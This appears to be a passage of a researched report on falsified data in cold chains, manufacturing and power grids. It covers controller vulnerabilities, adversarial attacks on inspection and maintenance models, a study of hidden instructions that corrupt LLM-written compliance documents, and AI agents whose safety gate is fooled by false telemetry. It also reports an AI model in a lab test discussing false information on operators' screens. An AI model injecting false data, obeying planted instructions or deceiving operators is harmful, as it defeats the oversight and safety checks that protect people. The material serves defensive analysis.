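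The MKT depends on the averaging period as well as the readings. If the load spent the 29 days before this one at 5 °C, its 30-day MKT is only 5.3 °C, and it passes. Anyone who can change the averaging period in the software can pass a warm load without altering a reading. A long period can also hide warm storage when there is no attacker. *USP Stimuli Article on the Correct Use of Mean Kinetic Temperature* gives an example of goods meant to be stored at 20 to 25 °C, where the 52-week MKT was an acceptable 23.98 °C although the 30-day MKT had reached 28.98 °C. The article recommends a 24-hour period for medicines kept at 2 to 8 °C.

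MKT also does not detect freezing. Twelve hours at −2 °C and twelve at 5 °C give an MKT of 2.2 °C, which looks acceptable, but the MHRA Inspectorate lists vaccines and insulin among the products that freezing can damage. The separate 2 °C minimum is there to catch such freezing.

Regulators and specialists disagree on how far to trust mean kinetic temperature (MKT) for cold goods. The MHRA Inspectorate accepts it only if the manufacturer has given an acceptable value for that product and the temperature record is complete from the factory onwards. It discourages other use because wholesalers have proposed MKT as a substitute for proper temperature control. Under that guidance, twelve hours at 14 °C would normally count as a failure before any MKT was calculated. *Why Not Use Mean Kinetic Temperature in Cold Applications?* (Daniel, 2017) advises Vaisala's customers to use MKT only for room-temperature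 storage. USP allows it for cold products, but its draft guidance warns that MKT alone is not enough and that the assessor also needs the actual temperatures, the length of the excursion and the period the average covers (*USP pre-posts Revision to General Chapter &lt;1079.2&gt; and Stimuli Article*). When a commenter asked whether the calculation must include every reading, USP answered that it must include all available data (*USP Publishes Summary of Comments on Chapter &lt;1079.2&gt; Regarding Mean Kinetic Temperature*).

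These conditions stop a company from picking a flattering average. They protect much less against false readings, because the duration, the peak and the MKT all come from the same logger. Calibration tests whether a logger measures correctly, but it won't reveal interference that stopped when the journey ended.

### Flaws in refrigeration controllers

An attacker who takes over a supervisory controller can reach all of a building's refrigeration at once. Copeland's E2 and E3 controllers run refrigeration, air conditioning and lighting in shops and other commercial buildings. On 2 September 2025, the security company Armis disclosed ten vulnerabilities, which it named "Frostbyte10", in these controllers (Armis, *Securing CPS*, 2025).

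Nine of the flaws were in the E3. They included a built-in administrator account with a predictable daily password, and unsigned firmware updates, which let an intruder with administrator access install forged firmware. The tenth let anyone who could reach an E2 over the network read or change its files without logging in. Armis reports that an attacker could combine flaws to run programs with full control of the device, and could change its parameters or switch systems off.

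Copeland fixed the E3 flaws in firmware 2.31F01. It declared the E2 end-of-life in October 2024, and Armis urges owners to move to the E3, so an E2 still in service probably remains exposed. Armis did not report an attack that used these flaws or demonstrate false temperatures. Someone with full control of such a controller could plausibly falsify what it reports, but this is inferred from the level of access.

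Claroty, another security company, found 23 vulnerabilities in a different Copeland product, the XWEB Pro. Copeland fixed them in firmware 1.13. The researchers built a small refrigerator, connected it to the real controllers and took control of them over the network. They could make the display show any temperature from −50 to 110 °C, whatever the probe measured. In a second demonstration, they switched off the fans, and the refrigerator slowly warmed up while the display continued to look normal.

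Claroty states that the display in that second demonstration kept receiving the probe's legitimate reading, but this reading should have risen with the temperature. Claroty's published description doesn't explain the discrepancy. The probe may have sat close to the cooling element, which can stay cold when no fan moves the air, or the program may have held an earlier value.

In Claroty's account of the Copeland test, the refrigerator's display was false, but the researchers did not show that they had altered the stored temperature history or suppressed an alarm. The test therefore does not demonstrate what the trade magazine Food & Drink Business reported, that such an attack could spoil stock without triggering an alarm or leaving a record. This matters for an AI agent because it would read the data feed or the history, not the display.

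Claroty's *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food* covers flaws in a widely used Danfoss controller, the AK-SM 800A. Danfoss has fixed them too, and Food & Drink Business gives R4.3.1 as the version to install. Installing updates and keeping the management page off the internet would block most of these attacks on both companies' products.

### The attack on an Israeli food producer

In May 2026, refrigeration engineers went to a food plant in Israel because its cold rooms and freezers were warming up. According to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, they expected a mechanical failure but found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers and changed the central controller's password to lock them out. The attacker had entered the company's network with remote-access software disguised as a Microsoft update. The security company Profero, which handled the response,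 blames Cyber Isnaad Front, a persona it says the Iranian state directs.

The plant had two carbon dioxide refrigeration systems. On the older one, the attacker changed setpoints, protection thresholds and alarm limits, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the attacker also erased the configuration that mapped the controller's inputs to sensors and its outputs to machines. The engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel to rebuild that configuration.

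The attacker caused the physical damage by switching the valves that regulate gas pressure to manual and fixing them open. Help Net Security reports that liquid carbon dioxide then flooded the compressors, which can't withstand it, and Cooling Post reports that three were destroyed. Help Net Security places the erased configuration in "a separate case", while Cooling Post places it at the same plant.

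Both describe manipulated commands and settings. Neither mentions a falsified temperature reading, so this was not a semantic attack on the plant's sensors. The changed alarm limits come closest to one, because they altered what the controller would treat as dangerous. The readings still showed the rooms getting warmer, which is how people noticed. ThreatCluster's *The War Between Wars*, a repost of an account of the attack, describes the first sign as a temperature reading, not a security alert. An attacker who had also falsified the display, as Claroty did in its laboratory, might have delayed the call to the engineers.

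On 2 November 2026, Cooling Post reported a second wave of attacks on the refrigerators and freezers of European supermarkets. RetailDetail then reported that pro-Russian hackers had claimed such an attack, and later carried a claim that Iran was behind one on French supermarkets. None of this is evidence that anyone falsified a temperature. Attackers can also stop a cold chain through its office computers. Computer Weekly's *Retail cyber attacks hit food distributor Peter Green Chilled* reports that ransomware forced the British company, which supplies Aldi, Sainsbury's and Tesco, to halt operations.

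No AI system was deceived by falsified readings in any of these incidents or laboratory tests, and no such case has been confirmed in the cold chain.

### What a blockchain temperature record protects

Companies that don't trust one another's records can keep them in a tamper-evident log. Such a log uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data and that changes if the data change at all. Each new entry includes the previous fingerprint:

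*h*ₖ = hash(*h*ₖ₋₁, readingₖ)

If a carrier later changes the 14 °C in hour 13 to 5 °C, the fingerprints for hour 13 and every later hour no longer match. The carrier could recompute them in its own copy of the log, but not in the copies that other companies hold. A blockchain is a log of this kind that several parties store and extend under shared rules.

This protects against some kinds of fraud, such as a wholesaler quietly dropping the warm hours before calculating the MKT. The log can also help show that a record is complete, which the MHRA Inspectorate requires before it accepts the calculation.

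A blockchain protects a reading once it enters the log but, like a signature, does not make it true. If a sensor reports 5 °C in a lorry at 14 °C, the blockchain preserves the false value as securely as it would the correct one. It also preserves misleading readings from a logger that touches an ice pack or that someone has assigned to the wrong pallet.

Some designs add a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that acts on the record, for example by paying the carrier if every reading stays within limits. The program can check only what is in the record, so it pays when a false reading of 5 °C hides an excursion and withholds payment from a carrier who did nothing wrong when a false reading of 16 °C is recorded.

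A shared log is more useful if the shipper and the carrier each put their own logger in the load, because neither company can change its figures after seeing the other's.

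## Manufacturing: falsified designs, inspections and machine data

A badly made part usually keeps its fault, so the right measurement can still find it later, whereas nobody can go back and measure how warm a lorry was last week. However, someone first has to suspect that the measurement is necessary. Before it reaches a customer, a product depends on a design file, machine settings, process measurements, an inspection and a certificate. People at each stage rely largely on data from earlier stages, so a faulty part can be shipped with documents that show no fault because of one false record.

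### An altered design file

In *dr0wned*, Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2016) carried out a complete attack, from breaking into a computer to crashing a drone. They targeted a desktop 3D printer of the kind a hobbyist might use to print replacement propellers. They used a phishing email to take control of the PC that ran the printer, then copied the propeller's design file, altered it and replaced the original.

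The altered design had small gaps inside the joint between the blades and the hub, where lift puts the most stress on the propeller. The part looked normal from the outside. The researchers couldn't predict the effect of a defect, so they needed the same model of printer and drone to find a version that worked. Holes they drilled by hand into the same joint did not make a propeller fail even at full speed, but propellers printed from some of the altered designs broke within seconds.

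In a bench test, a normal propeller ran at more than 15,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for over five minutes, while an altered one broke after about ten seconds, at 10,457 rpm. In the flight test, the drone had one altered propeller and three normal ones. It completed three rapid climbs, but during the fourth, after 1 minute and 43 seconds in the air, the altered propeller broke and the drone fell. The crash destroyed the camera and one motor and cracked the casing.

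The printer had made exactly the object that the file described. A design file specifies a target, as a setpoint does, so this attack gave the owner a false belief about the part without falsifying a sensor reading.

Several later checks could have caught the defect. Belikovetsky and colleagues point out that internal defects change a part's weight and balance, although a small gap might change them by less than the normal variation between prints. Manufacturers of load-bearing parts usually finish with a non-destructive test such as an ultrasonic scan, which can show cavities. A full-speed bench test would also reveal the defect if it lasted long enough, but ten seconds might not have been enough for the propeller that flew.

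The easiest check is to compare the file with the designer's original before printing, using a copy that the intruder can't reach. The scan also has to be compared with the original, because if the inspection software takes its reference shape from the altered file, the gaps count as part of the design and the propeller passes.

The experiment used a home PC and a cheap 3D printer that prints in plastic. Belikovetsky and colleagues argue that similar attacks could work on industrial printers that make metal parts for safety-critical systems, but they did not test one.

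### Machine settings and process measurements

A 3D printer can produce a weak part from a correct design. A milling machine cuts metal whose strength is already largely fixed, whereas a 3D printer creates the material as it builds the part. Temperature, speed and layer thickness affect how well the layers bond, and the printing direction affects where many parts are strongest and weakest. A part printed with the wrong settings can still have the right dimensions, in which case a gauge or calliper won't reveal the problem.

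An altered design file puts the same fault in every part made from it. Malicious software on the printer or its PC can change only some layers, or act only under certain conditions. Belikovetsky and colleagues cite Stuxnet as evidence that such selective changes are much harder to recognise as an attack. A later section covers Stuxnet and another sabotage program, fast16.

False process measurements have the same effect as wrong settings, but leave the settings looking correct. In an invented example, a furnace has to hold steel parts at 850 °C to harden them, but its sensor reads 40 °C too high. The controller relies on the false reading and holds the steel at 810 °C, so the parts may come out too soft. The batch record and the certificate both show 850 °C throughout. A hardness test on one part could reveal the problem that these documents miss.

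### How an inspection model misjudges a part

A camera-based inspection model often gives each image an anomaly score and rejects the part if the score exceeds a threshold. In *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) define an attack that changes each pixel of the image by at most a small amount. The attacker chooses the changes to lower the score if the part is defective and to raise it if the part is good.

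A simplified model shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

*A*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

If the attacker changes every pixel by *ε* in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by *ε* Σ|*w*ᵢ|. In an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1 and weights with an average absolute value of 0.002, a change of 0.01 per pixel is hard to see but lowers the score by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, a scratched part that scored 0.6 now scores 0.4 and passes. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but small changes accumulate in them in much the same way.

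Factories have few pictures of defects, so they often train these models only on good parts. Mirzaei and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to this, because the model never learns what an altered picture of a defect looks like. They distorted pictures of good parts to create artificial defects, then trained a model on attacked versions of both the original and the distorted pictures. Robust detection improved by 26.1% across several benchmark datasets.

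### An experiment on screw threads

Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Integrated and Robust Vision System*, tested three attacks on a model that finds scratches, breaks and corrosion on screw threads. With clean images, it found 79% of the defects, and 88% of the places it marked were real defects. (Another part of the paper gives 96% and 89% for clean images, without explaining the difference.)

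The strongest attack used the transparency channel that some image formats store alongside colour. The image looked normal to a person, but the model found only 13% of the defects, and fewer than 2% of its marks were correct. That works out to about 740 false marks for every 100 real defects, compared with about 11 on clean images. If a production line rejected parts at that rate, an engineer would soon check the camera.

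The other two attacks lowered the overall scores less but were better examples of semantic attacks. A shift in the image's colours reduced the share of defects found to 37%, so most bad parts would have passed inspection. With a small high-contrast patch, the model still found 84% of the defects, but only 75% of its marks were correct, which means about 28 false marks per 100 real defects. People can see both changes in the images, but few factories employ someone to check every image that an automatic system processes.

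All three attacks altered digital images. In a factory, an attacker would have to change the images between the camera and the model. The transparency attack also needs an inspection system that accepts images with a transparency channel. The attacker Fu and colleagues describe uses the model's output to calculate the changes.

As a defence, Fu and colleagues compare the picture a person would see with the picture the model receives, and flag the image if the two differ too much. The check takes less than 20 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. They validated it mainly against the transparency attack.

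They also recommend removing the transparency channel before inspection, but this may not help. Their own defence assumes that the model already ignores the channel, while a viewing program uses it to blend the image with a background. If so, removing the channel would leave the model with the same wrong picture. Rejecting any image with transparency would be safer, since inspection images do not need it.

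Vulnerability also depends on the product. *Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022) uses pictures from a Philips factory in the Netherlands. After a machine prints the logo on a product, a camera photographs it, and a neural network on an industrial server determines whether the product continues down the line or is discarded. An attacker would need access to the camera, that server or the server where staff train the network.

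In one set of tests by Anastasiou and colleagues, attacks that used the model itself to calculate small pixel changes greatly reduced its accuracy on a decorative shaver part but only slightly on printed logos. Some attacks left visible noise. Training the model on attacked images was the best general defence. The researchers also trained a second model to recognise attacked images, with good results, but they trained it on one attack method at a time, so the results don't show how it would handle a method it wasn't trained on.

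A wrong verdict from a camera inspection can carry over into the written report. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes an inspection system that uses fixed rules to turn the model's confidence and the defect's severity into a quality recommendation, and then helps write the report. The rules make the recommendation predictable, but a deceived model can have very high confidence, and the report would then contain a coherent explanation of a wrong verdict.

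### False readings and predicted failures

A worn bearing usually vibrates more and runs hotter. Predictive maintenance uses such signs to estimate a machine's remaining useful life, the time until it needs repair or replacement. An attacker can make a worn bearing look newer by lowering the vibration reading, or make a good one look worn by raising it.

*False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019) measured how far such a prediction can go wrong. The study used NASA's simulated data for aircraft engines with 21 sensors and falsified the readings from three of them. The attack began after 130 flight hours, around the time the engines start to wear, and lasted either 20 hours or until the end of the engine's life. The false readings differed from the true ones by 0.01% to 0.05% and stayed within the limits on the sensors' data sheets.

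The table gives the root mean square error, a typical size for the error in predicted life, in flight hours.

| Prediction model | No attack | 20 hours, constant error | 20 hours, random error | To end of life, constant error | To end of life, random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 7.5 | 31.5 | 46.9 | 85.1 | 139.2 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 5.4 | 17.6 | 19.3 | 35.4 | 43.8 |

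A change of 0.05% probably matters so much because the models measure each reading against that sensor's normal range, which can be very narrow. If a temperature rises only from 642 to 644 degrees over an engine's whole life, a 0.05% change is about 0.32 degrees, or 16% of the total rise.

For one engine, the life predicted by two of the three models jumped to around 200 hours while the true figure was falling below 100. After the short attack, which supplied 20 hours of false data, the predictions took more than 45 hours to recover, because the models use the last 80 or 100 hours of readings and the false ones stay in that window. A version of the recurrent network with a shorter window was least affected by the attacks, although its errors on true data were slightly larger than those of the most accurate model.

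Mode and colleagues assumed that the only defence was a range check on each sensor. Comparing the sensors' readings with one another might have caught the attack. The attack also wasn't designed to produce a particular wrong answer. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) covers an attacker who wants a specific error and calculates the changes needed to bring maintenance forward or delay it.

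Both choices cause harm, but their costs differ. Mode and colleagues describe both without estimating the costs, so the following numbers are invented. A machine fails after 240 hours of use, and the plant services it when the predicted remaining life falls to 30 hours. A planned service costs €10,000 and a failure €100,000.

- With correct predictions, the service comes at 210 hours. In 8,400 hours of operation, the plant pays for 40 services, or €400,000.
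- If predictions are 35 hours too high, the alarm would come at 245 hours, five hours after the machine has failed. Each failure costs €90,000 more than the service it replaces.
- If predictions are 35 hours too low, the service comes at 175 hours. The plant pays for 48 services, which is €80,000 more than necessary.

In this example, one missed failure costs more than a year of needless services. But people investigate when a machine breaks, while a plant that services its machines too often might keep paying the extra cost for years. A technician who records the wear on each replaced part could find the error in both cases.

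### Text injection in compliance documents

Companies have started to use language models to turn datasheets and inspection notes into the documents that customers and regulators ask for. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested whether hidden instructions could corrupt six of these tasks:

- turning a datasheet into a standard product record
- summarising hazards from a chemical safety sheet
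- writing work orders from sensor logs and maintenance notes
- extracting data from suppliers' quotes
- writing inspection reports from an inspector's notes
- classifying goods for customs

The instructions were either in the source document, where a dishonest supplier could put them, or at the end of the prompt, which would require access to the company's own software. They told the model to ignore its task, leave something out, change a fact, break the required format or leak confidential information.

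Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded. The rate was 57.0% for instructions in the document and 73.2% for those in the prompt. Instructions to change a fact worked best, with success rates from 74% for suppliers' quotes to 97% for maintenance work orders. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction, which a model should often accept.

Attack success depended most on the model. Attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small open-weight models and 55.8% of the time against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They succeeded 10.7% of the time against a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic (the paper gives its version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another). The overall rate of 65.1% therefore depends heavily on which models were tested. But attacks that instructed the model to change a fact succeeded 45% of the time against the Claude model and every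 time against GPT-4o.

Watson and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the output contained a known marker from it. This could count a warning as a successful attack, because a model that reports an instruction may repeat the marker. In one case, the Claude model noticed a confidential reference number that didn't belong in a quote, flagged it for review and printed the number in the warning. The researchers used synthetic source documents and didn't check whether the output documents were otherwise correct.

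They tested no defences, but they mention human review, detection tools and defensive prompts, and recommend comparing each fact with several sources. Comparing sources is the most useful measure here because it also works against a document that contains a false number but no instruction. For example, a program can check an inspection report against the measuring instrument's own file without using a language model.

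### Batches that nobody can vouch for

A factory can repair its machines after an attack and still be unable to sell what it made. The Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Factory Is Still Running* describes a hypothetical maker of precision parts that finds an intruder in its control system. The machines work, but nobody knows which temperatures, pressures and inspection results are true. Restoring a server doesn't prove that the parts made during the intrusion meet their specifications. The buyer may have to stop its own assembly line until both companies know which parts are safe to use.

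The article bases its concern on tests by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton in a laboratory modelled on a factory. In one test, an AI model went from the edge of the network to taking actions inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. Humans approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. One model discussed showing false information on the operators' screens, but the tests did not show that it could deceive an operator with false measurements.

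The size of the loss depends on how long the records have been in doubt. Staff can release everything made before the last independent check that confirmed the records, but must hold everything made since. If a plant makes 2,000 parts a day and an outside laboratory checks the process once a week, up to 14,000 parts could be in question. A daily check would reduce that to 2,000.

### Retained samples and independent measurement

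Many manufacturers keep a few parts from each batch as retained samples. An intruder who can edit a database remotely can't alter these parts. A laboratory can measure their size, hardness or composition, cut them open, or load them until they break. These tests can show that a batch was good even if the furnace record can't be trusted.

The number of samples matters. If a fraction *p* of the batch is faulty and the laboratory tests *n* randomly chosen parts, the chance that all of them are good is

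(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 10% of the parts are faulty and the laboratory tests five, it would find nothing wrong 59% of the time. To be 95% sure of finding at least one faulty part, it would have to test 29. It would have to test 299 if 1% were faulty, and 2,995 if 0.1% were.

A few samples are therefore enough to detect a fault that affects every part, such as one caused by an altered design file or a furnace that was too cool all day. They are likely to miss faults if malicious software spoils only an occasional part, particularly if the attacker knows that the plant always keeps the first parts of a batch as samples. The plant may then have to scan every part or scrap the batch. It may have to do the same for products where even one fault in many thousands is too many, because no practical number of samples could replace the lost process record.

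The new measurements also have to be independent. The laboratory needs its own calibrated instruments and a copy of the specification from before the intrusion. Otherwise, it may approve parts that match a false design. A separate temperature recorder in the furnace, with its own sensor and memory, could make testing unnecessary for many batches, because staff could release those whose two temperature records agree.

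Eurasia Review recommends that buyers and suppliers agree in advance which batches to hold, which records to preserve, who may release the goods and how to notify the receiving plant. It also suggests a joint exercise that starts with a compromised display and doubtful batch records and ends only when the buyer has decided what evidence it would accept.

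## Power grids: when an AI agent and its safety check share false data

Grid operators feed the result of state estimation into much of their other software. A false estimate can therefore lead to a wrong command to a power station, a wrong electricity price or a wrong limit on someone's solar panels.

### What depends on the state estimate

According to ERCOT's *State Estimator Standards* (2006), the Texas grid operator uses the state estimate for congestion management, which keeps lines from carrying too much power, and contingency analysis, which works out what would happen if a line or generator failed. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, also uses the estimate for dispatch, which means deciding how much each generator should produce. PJM's draft market rules (2021) describe the estimate as an input to the program that finds the cheapest safe dispatch. The program that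 calculates prices every five minutes also takes a file from the state estimator. According to PJM slides (2019), that pricing program runs and approves its cases automatically.

Some operators now use state estimation to limit solar exports from individual customers. *Maximising distributed energy resources using state estimation* (Livingston, 2022) describes a system in Queensland, Australia, that estimates the voltages in a local network and calculates how much each customer may export or import. The network has few sensors beyond its main substations, so without the estimate the utility would have to set cautious limits based mostly on substation readings. According to Energex's *About Dynamic Connections*, the utility sends an updated limit to each participating customer's system every five minutes.

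### Can false measurements overload a line?

An attacker can make a dispatch program overload a power line by falsifying where demand is. In a hypothetical example, a line from a cheap power station is carrying its limit of 100 MW. The attacker alters the readings so that demand seems to have shifted from one town to another and the line seems to carry only 90 MW, while total demand looks unchanged. The dispatch program raises the cheap station's output to use the apparent 10 MW of spare capacity, and the line now carries 110 MW.

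Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, showed in simulation that moderate shifts of this kind could overload transmission lines. Two of the three later worked on a study that greatly qualified this result, *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The study used a simulated 2,000-bus grid covering the area of Texas. Its dispatch program followed the N-1 rule that real operators use, which requires the grid to be able to lose any one line or generator without overloading the rest.

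The older attack failed on this grid. Even at peak demand, the most heavily loaded line or transformer was at only 77% of its limit, because the operator had left spare capacity for outages. Making it look less loaded therefore did not cause the dispatch program to send more power through it.

Chu and colleagues then assumed a much stronger attacker, who knew exactly how the operator's contingency and dispatch programs worked. They chose 25 cases where a line or transformer would come close to its limit after a particular outage. The false data caused an overload in 8 of them, usually of less than 10%, and only if the outage happened. In one of these 8 cases, the operator's analysis showed no overload. Attacks targeting the five lines and transformers most heavily loaded in normal operation caused no overloads, even when the false readings could change the apparent demand at each bus by up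 to 90%.

One of the successful attacks required control of the measurements at more than 800 buses, almost half the grid. The attacker would also have to cause the outage or wait for it, and Chu and colleagues point out that someone able to disconnect lines at will could cause a blackout without false data. Their study is a good reason to doubt that false measurements alone could easily damage a well-run transmission grid. However, it covers only overloads, and false data can do financial harm without overloading anything, as in the simulation described earlier where the electricity price at one bus more than doubled.

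Local distribution grids have less of this protection. They have few meters, so an attacker has less data to falsify, and flexible export limits are meant to use up the grid's spare capacity.

### An agent and a digital twin that use the same data

When solar panels send power back through a local line, its voltage rises. Engineers give voltages as a fraction of the nominal value, and a common upper limit is 1.05, or 126 volts on a 120-volt supply. On a sunny day with little demand, the operator may have to curtail the panels (cap their output) to keep the voltage below the limit.

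Suppose an AI agent decides when to lift those caps. Since an agent can make mistakes, designers add a safety gate, a check outside the agent that decides whether a proposed action goes ahead. The gate can use a digital twin, a software model of the network that it keeps up to date with live data. The twin starts from the estimated voltage *v̂* at each point, calculates the rise *Δv̂* that the extra solar power would cause, and approves the request if

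*v̂* + *Δv̂* ≤ 1.05

everywhere on the network.

*TwinGridShield* (2026) describes a safety check for transmission grids in which a language model proposes an action and a deterministic program tests it on a model of the network, called a digital twin, before releasing it. Under the paper's formal rule, the program blocks every command that breaks an encoded limit, provided the twin and the measurements are accurate. Unsafe approvals rose to 30% when the line ratings in the twin's records were 20% too high. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) uses a similar check in an agent that assesses requests to connect new equipment to the grid. The agent has to base each approval on simulation results, with voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit in normal operation. This stops the language model from inventing a result, but the simulation would still give a wrong answer if its network model were wrong.

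Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, calls this problem shared-evidence failure. The agent and the gate that checks its requests rely on the same state estimate and network records. If these are false, a harmful action can appear justified, so the agent proposes it and the gate approves it for the same reasons. Their agreement adds no evidence about the actual grid. Under the paper's formal definition, false data or records cause a shared-evidence failure if the gate approves a request whose actual result breaks the voltage limits.

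Safety engineers have long called this general problem common-cause failure. Two pumps don't back each other up if they run off the same power cable. The remedy is to find out what each check depends on, which Xia calls its provenance, and to make sure that at least one check doesn't depend on the same thing as the others.

In Bahi and Masrur's grid simulation, the models produced false numbers from correct measurements. With a verifier that compared the models' messages with the measurements, every bus stayed within the voltage limits on the test days. The verifier still missed most messages that were out of date but internally consistent, and it would have much less reliable data to check against if the measurements themselves were false.

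### Why false solar data barely change the residuals

Owners of solar systems often send their output data to the grid operator through a manufacturer's cloud service. The Forescout research showed that an attacker may be able to take over such a service. These data have an unusually strong effect on the state estimate because there are few other measurements to compare them with.

In a hypothetical example, a solar farm produces 100 kW, and its telemetry has a typical error of 1 kW. The only other evidence is a calculation from demand forecasts, with a typical error of 10 kW. The estimator weights each source by the inverse square of its typical error, so the telemetry counts for 100 times as much as the calculation.

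The attacker changes the telemetry to 80 kW. The calculation still gives 100 kW, so the estimate becomes

(1 × 80 + 0.01 × 100) / 1.01 = 80.2 kW

The false reading differs from the estimate by 0.2 kW. The calculated value differs from the estimate by 19.8 kW, about twice the calculation's typical error. The total score is 4.0, below the 1% alarm threshold of 6.6 for one spare reading. If the farm had a second meter as accurate as the first, the same false reading would produce a score of 200.

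When a reading changes, its own estimate moves by a fraction of that change, which engineers call the reading's leverage. Here the leverage is 0.99, so 1% of the change remains in the reading's own residual. In Xia's simulated grid, the median share left in the residual was also 1.0% for the solar systems' active power, which does useful work. It was 2.4% for their reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work but affects the voltage, and 6.5% for the demand forecasts.

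An attacker who controls only the solar telemetry may be unable to carry out an exact attack of the form *a* = *Hc*, but hardly needs one with leverage this high.

### Xia's simulated feeder

Xia tested the idea on the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard model of a local distribution grid, with 26 added solar systems totaling 8.13 MW. One simulation represented the real grid, and neither the agent nor the gate had access to it. The operator's digital twin was a separate model built from network records and simulated measurements. A hidden program then determined what each approved request would actually have done.

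Each request, made around midday, was to export more power from two to five solar systems that were curtailed to at most 20% of what they could produce. Xia set the size of each request so that the highest real voltage afterwards would be either safe (1.04 to 1.0495) or unsafe (1.0505 to 1.065). Some of the 1,654 cases had accurate data, and the others had false telemetry or wrong network records.

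The requests are difficult by design, so the percentages below don't estimate how often unsafe decisions would occur on a working grid. A small error in the estimated voltage wouldn't change the answer when the voltage is far from its limit. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and it uses one feeder and snapshots of the grid instead of a continuous day of operation. Nobody has yet reported the same experiment on other grids or with real equipment.

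The simulated attacker controlled the telemetry from all 26 solar systems and knew the operator's model and measurements, but could not change the substation readings or the customers' electricity meters.

### Results under false telemetry

With accurate data, the ordinary gate, which combines the twin with bad-data detection, approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. Under attack, it approved 95% of unsafe requests.

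The attack was hard to see in the data. When the attacker aimed for a predicted voltage just below the limit, the residual score typically rose by 0.9, while it would have taken a rise of about 30 to trigger an alarm. The largest change to any reported solar voltage was typically about half a percent.

The table compares the gates. The phase-label column concerns an error in the network records, explained further below.

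| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under false telemetry | Unsafe requests approved with a wrong phase label | Safe requests rejected with accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin alone | 100% | 43% | 2% |
| Twin with bad-data detection | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| The same, asking the solar systems again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
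| Independent meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Independent meters in an anchored check | 3.2% | 28% | 21% |
| Anchored check and probe | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

Asking the solar systems for their voltages again made almost no difference, because the attacker controlled the channel and gave the same false answers.

A margin is the simplest precaution. With a margin of 0.5%, the gate approves a request only if the predicted voltage stays at or below about 1.045. But an attacker who knows the margin can keep the predicted voltage under that lower limit, and the gate also rejects many safe requests. With a margin of 1%, the gate rejected every safe request in the test and still approved 22% of the unsafe ones.

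The attack succeeded less often when the attacker could falsify only the telemetry of the group making the request. The other solar systems' accurate readings contradicted the false ones, so the twin with bad-data detection approved only 39% of unsafe requests.

### The anchored check

Xia's gate also reads four customer electricity meters, whose data reach the operator through a channel the attacker does not control. How the gate uses those readings made a large difference.

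The gate still approved 58% of unsafe requests when it compared the meters with the estimate and rejected any request where the two disagreed. The meters have a typical error of about 0.3%, so the test has to accept small differences, and near the limit an attacker needs only a small difference.

The anchored check works differently. It starts from the meter reading *y* and adds the rise that the twin predicts:

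*y* + *Δv̂* ≤ 1.05

The request goes ahead only if this holds at all four meters and the ordinary gate approves as well.

In an invented example, the real voltage is 1.041, and the request would raise it by 0.014 to an unsafe 1.055. The attacker has lowered the estimate to 1.034.

| Check | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary twin | 1.034 + 0.014 = 1.048 | Approves |
| Comparison with a meter | 1.041 − 1.034 = 0.007, or about twice the meter's typical error | Sees no clear contradiction |
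| Anchored check | 1.041 + 0.014 = 1.055 | Rejects |

The last calculation no longer uses the false estimate of 1.034. If the request passes, the real voltage at that meter can exceed the limit by at most the error in the meter reading plus the error in the predicted rise. Even a meter that read 0.003 too low would give 1.052 here, and the gate would still reject the request.

That guarantee covers only the four points where the gate has a meter reading, so the choice of points matters. The gate picks those with the largest predicted voltage rise. When Xia made it pick those with the highest predicted voltage instead, unsafe approvals increased from 3.2% to 15%, because the attacker could make the most dangerous point look harmless and keep the gate from checking it.

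The drawback is more false alarms near the limit, where a meter that reads slightly high can make a safe request look like a violation. The anchored check rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only about 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% below it. With the probe included, increasing the number of meters from one to sixteen cut the share of unsafe requests approved from 19% to 0.2%, but raised the share of safe requests rejected from 11% to 37%. Both rates fell when Xia reduced the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1%, with the anchored check's unsafe approvals dropping from 4.0% to 1.4% and its rejections of safe requests from 36% to 9%.

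The check works only if the attacker cannot access the meters. The meters also take minutes to return a requested reading, so the check is better suited to decisions about export limits than to those that must be made within seconds.

### Why the same readings helped the estimator less

Under false telemetry, the anchored check approved 8% of unsafe requests, while the state estimator with the four meter readings added approved 32%, even though the estimator is designed to combine measurements. For this comparison, Xia set both gates to reject 10% of safe requests in one half of the cases and then tested them on the other half. There they rejected 15% to 18% of safe requests, with no significant difference between them.

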